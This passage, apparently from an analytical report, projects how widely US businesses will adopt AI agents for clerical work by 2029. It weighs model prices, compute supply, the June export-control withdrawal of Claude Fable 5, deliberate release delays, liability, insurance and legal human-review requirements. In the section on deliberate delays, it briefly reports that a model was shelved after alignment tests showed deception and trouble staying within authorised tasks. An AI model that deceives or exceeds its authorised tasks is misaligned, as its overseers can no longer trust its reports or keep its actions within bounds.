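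The difference should show sooner at AI companies, which have early access to the best models, a strong motive to use them and plenty of people who can connect them to other software. If their own accounts, purchasing and support departments still need about as many people per transaction at the end of 2027, that would be strong evidence against the fast view, because automation should be easiest there. If those departments run with hardly anyone, that would be good evidence of what the models can do, but much weaker evidence of what will happen at other companies, such as a furniture company with a 15-year-old ledger system.

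For the fast view to be right about the disputed invoice, by December 2029 an agent that finds an outdated price on the purchase order would have to suspect that somebody had agreed to a new one, contact the purchasing manager and have the authority to pay the $750. Better training could teach the agent to do the first two, but the company has to grant the authority. On the slow view, many companies still won't have done so.

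## What could speed up or slow down the spread of agents?

Falling prices will probably speed the spread of agents over the next three years. Interrupted access to models, deliberate delays by AI companies and uncertainty about liability will probably slow it a little. On a straight-line projection, about 13% of US businesses will be scaling agents in December 2029, compared with perhaps 6% now, and none of the four influences seems likely to change that figure by more than about three percentage points. They could have a much larger effect on what agents are allowed to do without a person checking their work.

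### Price and computing power

Agents need far more computing than chatbots because the scaffold sends the whole prompt back to the model in every round, and the prompt keeps growing. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes that an ordinary request uses 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, while an agent's request uses 25,000 or even 128,000 tokens of input for the same output.

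*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the price of Claude Fable 5.2 as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, an ordinary request costs about 10 cents. An invoice dispute that takes 20 rounds, each with 25,000 tokens of input, costs $4.80, or 46 times as much. However, the computer can reuse most of the text from the previous round. In the agent sessions described in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), it could reuse over 95%. If the AI company charges a tenth of the normal price for reused text, the dispute costs about $1.40.

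The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Agent capacity grew faster partly because memory speed has been growing faster than arithmetic speed. Long sessions depend heavily on memory speed, since a chip has to reread the stored session from memory for every token it produces.

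Demand seems to be growing even faster than capacity. In the spring, Epoch AI estimated that demand was growing roughly tenfold a year, based on imperfect evidence such as the number of tokens that Google processes. After three years at these rates, demand would be 1,000 times as high as now and capacity only 97 times as high. Both trends can continue only if people move to smaller models that need less computing per token. Otherwise, prices will rise or AI companies will ration use, as Anthropic has already done by cutting quotas at busy times.

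The price of using AI models has fallen very fast so far. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the price of reaching a given test score has dropped about 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a hard science exam in early 2025, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The decline slows from 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. These tests cover mathematics, science and games, so the price of reliable office work may fall more slowly.

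A shortage of capacity could offset part of the fall in prices. If demand grows tenfold and capacity 4.6-fold, and each 1% rise in price reduces demand by 1%, the shortage alone would raise prices 2.2-fold a year, but the price of a given level of performance would still fall about sixfold.

The agent's price doesn't matter much for work that a person checks. In the earlier example, delegating a disputed invoice costs $39 on average instead of $60, and only $3 of that pays for the agent. If the agent's price fell 13-fold, the total would fall only to about $36. The price would have to rise eightfold, to $24, before the company stopped saving money.

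Price matters much more for small tasks that people don't check. Sorting an email takes a clerk perhaps ten seconds, which costs 17 cents at $60 an hour. If Fable 5.2 needs one ordinary request to do it, the 10-cent charge uses up most of the saving. Kan and colleagues think the best model is too expensive for this kind of task. At a thirteenth of the price, the request would cost less than a cent.

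A company doesn't have to wait for that, because it can use a smaller model now. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic advises customers to use Opus 5.5 for most tasks and the small Haiku 5.5 for simple, high-volume work such as classification. A company should first test whether the small model misses requests, as an earlier Haiku did in AutoBuddy's simulated mailboxes. There will probably be enough chips for this kind of work. In the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) reports Epoch's estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models.

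About a fifth of respondents to McKinsey's survey said running costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI. If cost also stops a fifth of the businesses that would otherwise be scaling agents by December 2029, removing that obstacle would raise the share of businesses scaling them from 13% to about 16%. Cheaper models alone probably couldn't add much more than that, because most of the constrained organisations already use AI and would mostly use more of it.

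### Losing access to a model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and switched it off for everyone that Friday. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the US government had ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable or its more restricted sibling, Mythos. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Louie reports in *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* that Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones in real time, so it withdrew both models worldwide. Its older models stayed available.

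The government lifted the controls at the end of the month, and Fable 5 was back on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce. Customers could hardly have foreseen the order, which was not public. S&P Global (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued it without consulting other agencies, and that an official said the department didn't have to consult them.

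Suppose an accounts department gets 40 disputed invoices a day and a clerk working alone needs an hour for each. The department needs five clerks. With the agent from the earlier example, clerks spend an average of 36 minutes per invoice checking the agent's work and redoing what they reject, so three can keep up. If those three lose the agent, they fall behind by 16 invoices a day and have 192 waiting after 12 working days, which is how long Fable 5 was unavailable. With a weaker model whose work passes half the time, the backlog would be 96.

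The department can get that benefit only if it has prepared for the switch. Most companies that replaced a model in a working system needed at least a few weeks of engineering, so a company that started the day Fable 5 was withdrawn might have finished after it came back. Louie recommends keeping test cases and instructions in a form that works with any supplier's model, choosing a fallback model in advance and practising the switch every quarter. The company should also decide which tasks can continue at lower quality. A weaker model can go on sorting the mail, for example, while letters to suppliers can probably wait for a clerk.

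A second American supplier offers only partial protection, because the same government can restrict both. The German broadcaster DW reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, so a company can instead run one on its own computers, where no supplier can switch it off. Such models are weaker than the best closed ones. In cybersecurity, for example, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

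June was a mild test, since Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few customers can have depended on it. But even if a company lost its agent for 12 working days every year, with no fallback, it would lose only about 5% of the year's savings, which is unlikely to deter many companies. The risk of losing access gives companies a reason to keep a few more clerks than the agent requires, and it may make foreign companies reluctant to build on American models at all. The effect on the share of US businesses scaling agents would probably be less than one percentage point. A permanent ban on foreign access would slow adoption far more, but mostly outside the United States.

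### Deliberate delays

AI companies have also held back their own models. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The problems reportedly included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer for a new model, and those who wanted an agent to do their bookkeeping may well have been better off without the shelved one.

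Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, which are programs that detect and block misuse (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security work. The delay could grow if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to Nolan (2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

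None of this removes access to existing models. Anthropic still sells Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and its smaller models, and companies have barely begun to use what these can do. A company that starts connecting Opus 5.5 to its ledger in January can spend most of 2027 testing it on old disputes, recording unwritten rules and gradually removing approval steps. Better scaffolds and connectors can also improve its results without a new model. A release pause may make this work easier, because the company doesn't have to repeat its tests for a new model every few months.

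A longer delay would matter more, but still not much for routine work. If every new model arrived six months late from now on, the best agents in December 2029 would be 80% reliable on tasks of about 72 hours instead of 130, assuming the slower trend, in which time horizons double every seven months. Hardly any clerical task takes that long. The delay would matter more at 99% reliability, where the horizon would be about half an hour instead of an hour. Companies would then have to keep checking some tasks they could otherwise have left to the agent.

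If adoption slipped by the same six months, the share of businesses scaling agents in December 2029 would be about 12% instead of 13%. This assumes gradual adoption. The AI Futures Project says AI able to do all white-collar work could arrive before 2028 and would then help install itself. If that is right, a delay of a year or two could postpone most of the change in offices until after 2029.

So far AI companies have not proposed anything that drastic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, but wants legislation that includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The rule would slow research but not stop a company from selling the model in the meantime. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicted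 that progress "will still seem fast" after a slowdown.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

A company is usually responsible for what its AI agents do. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can make a contract for a company even if no person reviewed the contract. If an agent promises a supplier $750, the company may therefore have to pay.

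Courts have been unsympathetic to the argument that software is responsible for its own mistakes. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled against Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a chatbot that gives wrong information is a simpler case than an agent that moves money, but the same reasoning would apply to both.

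Suppliers of AI systems may be liable too. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, go ahead on the theory that the company had acted as an agent of the employers. In 2025 the judge let applicants pursue age-discrimination claims as a group. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

A company will usually recover little of an ordinary business loss from its supplier, because software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a department that pays $3 per dispute for 10,000 disputes a year could recover at most $30,000 of a $50,000 payment to a fraudster. The European Union's new product liability rules, which cover software sold from 9 December 2026, won't help the department either, because they compensate people for injuries, damaged private property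 and lost personal data, but not businesses for lost money.

A company can't assume that its existing insurance policy covers an agent, though it may be able to buy cover separately. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a much broader exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes, which would normally include a wrong promise to a customer. Specialist firms such as Armilla have begun to sell insurance against AI errors.

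Insurance can change which tasks are worth delegating. In the disputed-invoice example, delegation stops saving money once unnoticed errors exceed about 1.05% of invoices. If an insurer or supplier paid half of each loss, that limit would rise to about 2.1%, before counting the premium. An insurer that has seen thousands of claims would also know much better than a single accounts department how often agents make expensive mistakes. It could offer lower premiums to companies that keep good logs and approval steps.

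### When the law requires a person

Most laws on automated decisions protect individuals, so they don't cover disputes between two companies. The European Union's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. Where the law permits such a decision, the person can generally ask for a human to review it. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Britain loosened its rules on automated decisions in 2025 but kept a right to human intervention.

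Having someone click "approve" may not be enough to stop a decision from legally counting as automated. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender makes the final choice. Businesses must comply with California's rules on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing by January 2027. A business avoids these rules only if a person understands the system's output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. A clerk who approves 40 rejections an hour would probably not meet that standard.

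Required review limits how much a company can save. If the agent costs $3 per decision and a proper check costs $15, each decision costs $18 even if the agent never makes a mistake. Cheaper models can reduce only the $3. The requirement changes little for most companies now, since people already verify about two-thirds of agents' decisions. It will matter more by 2029 if agents become reliable enough that companies would otherwise stop checking.

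Liability and review rules together might lower the share of businesses scaling agents in December 2029 by about one percentage point. This is a guess, because no survey shows how many companies would adopt agents if the law were clearer. The effect will be strongest in personnel, lending and public benefits, where much of the routine work involves decisions about people. Clearer rules could also encourage adoption, because a finance director can plan for a known cost more easily than for an open-ended risk.

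### Capability or adoption?

AI companies need chips both to develop new models and to run existing ones, so a shortage could slow research and also slow adoption by raising customers' prices. Deliberately delaying the training of new models affects capability first. If only the release is delayed, the AI company already has the capability but its customers don't, so public test scores will understate what the best models can do.

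Export controls like those of June affect only adoption, at least in the short run, since Fable 5 was just as capable while Anthropic had it switched off. Liability and rules on human review also do not change what the models can do. If agents keep improving in tests over the next three years but insurers refuse to cover them, accounts departments may use them for nearly all the drafting and still have a clerk approve every payment.
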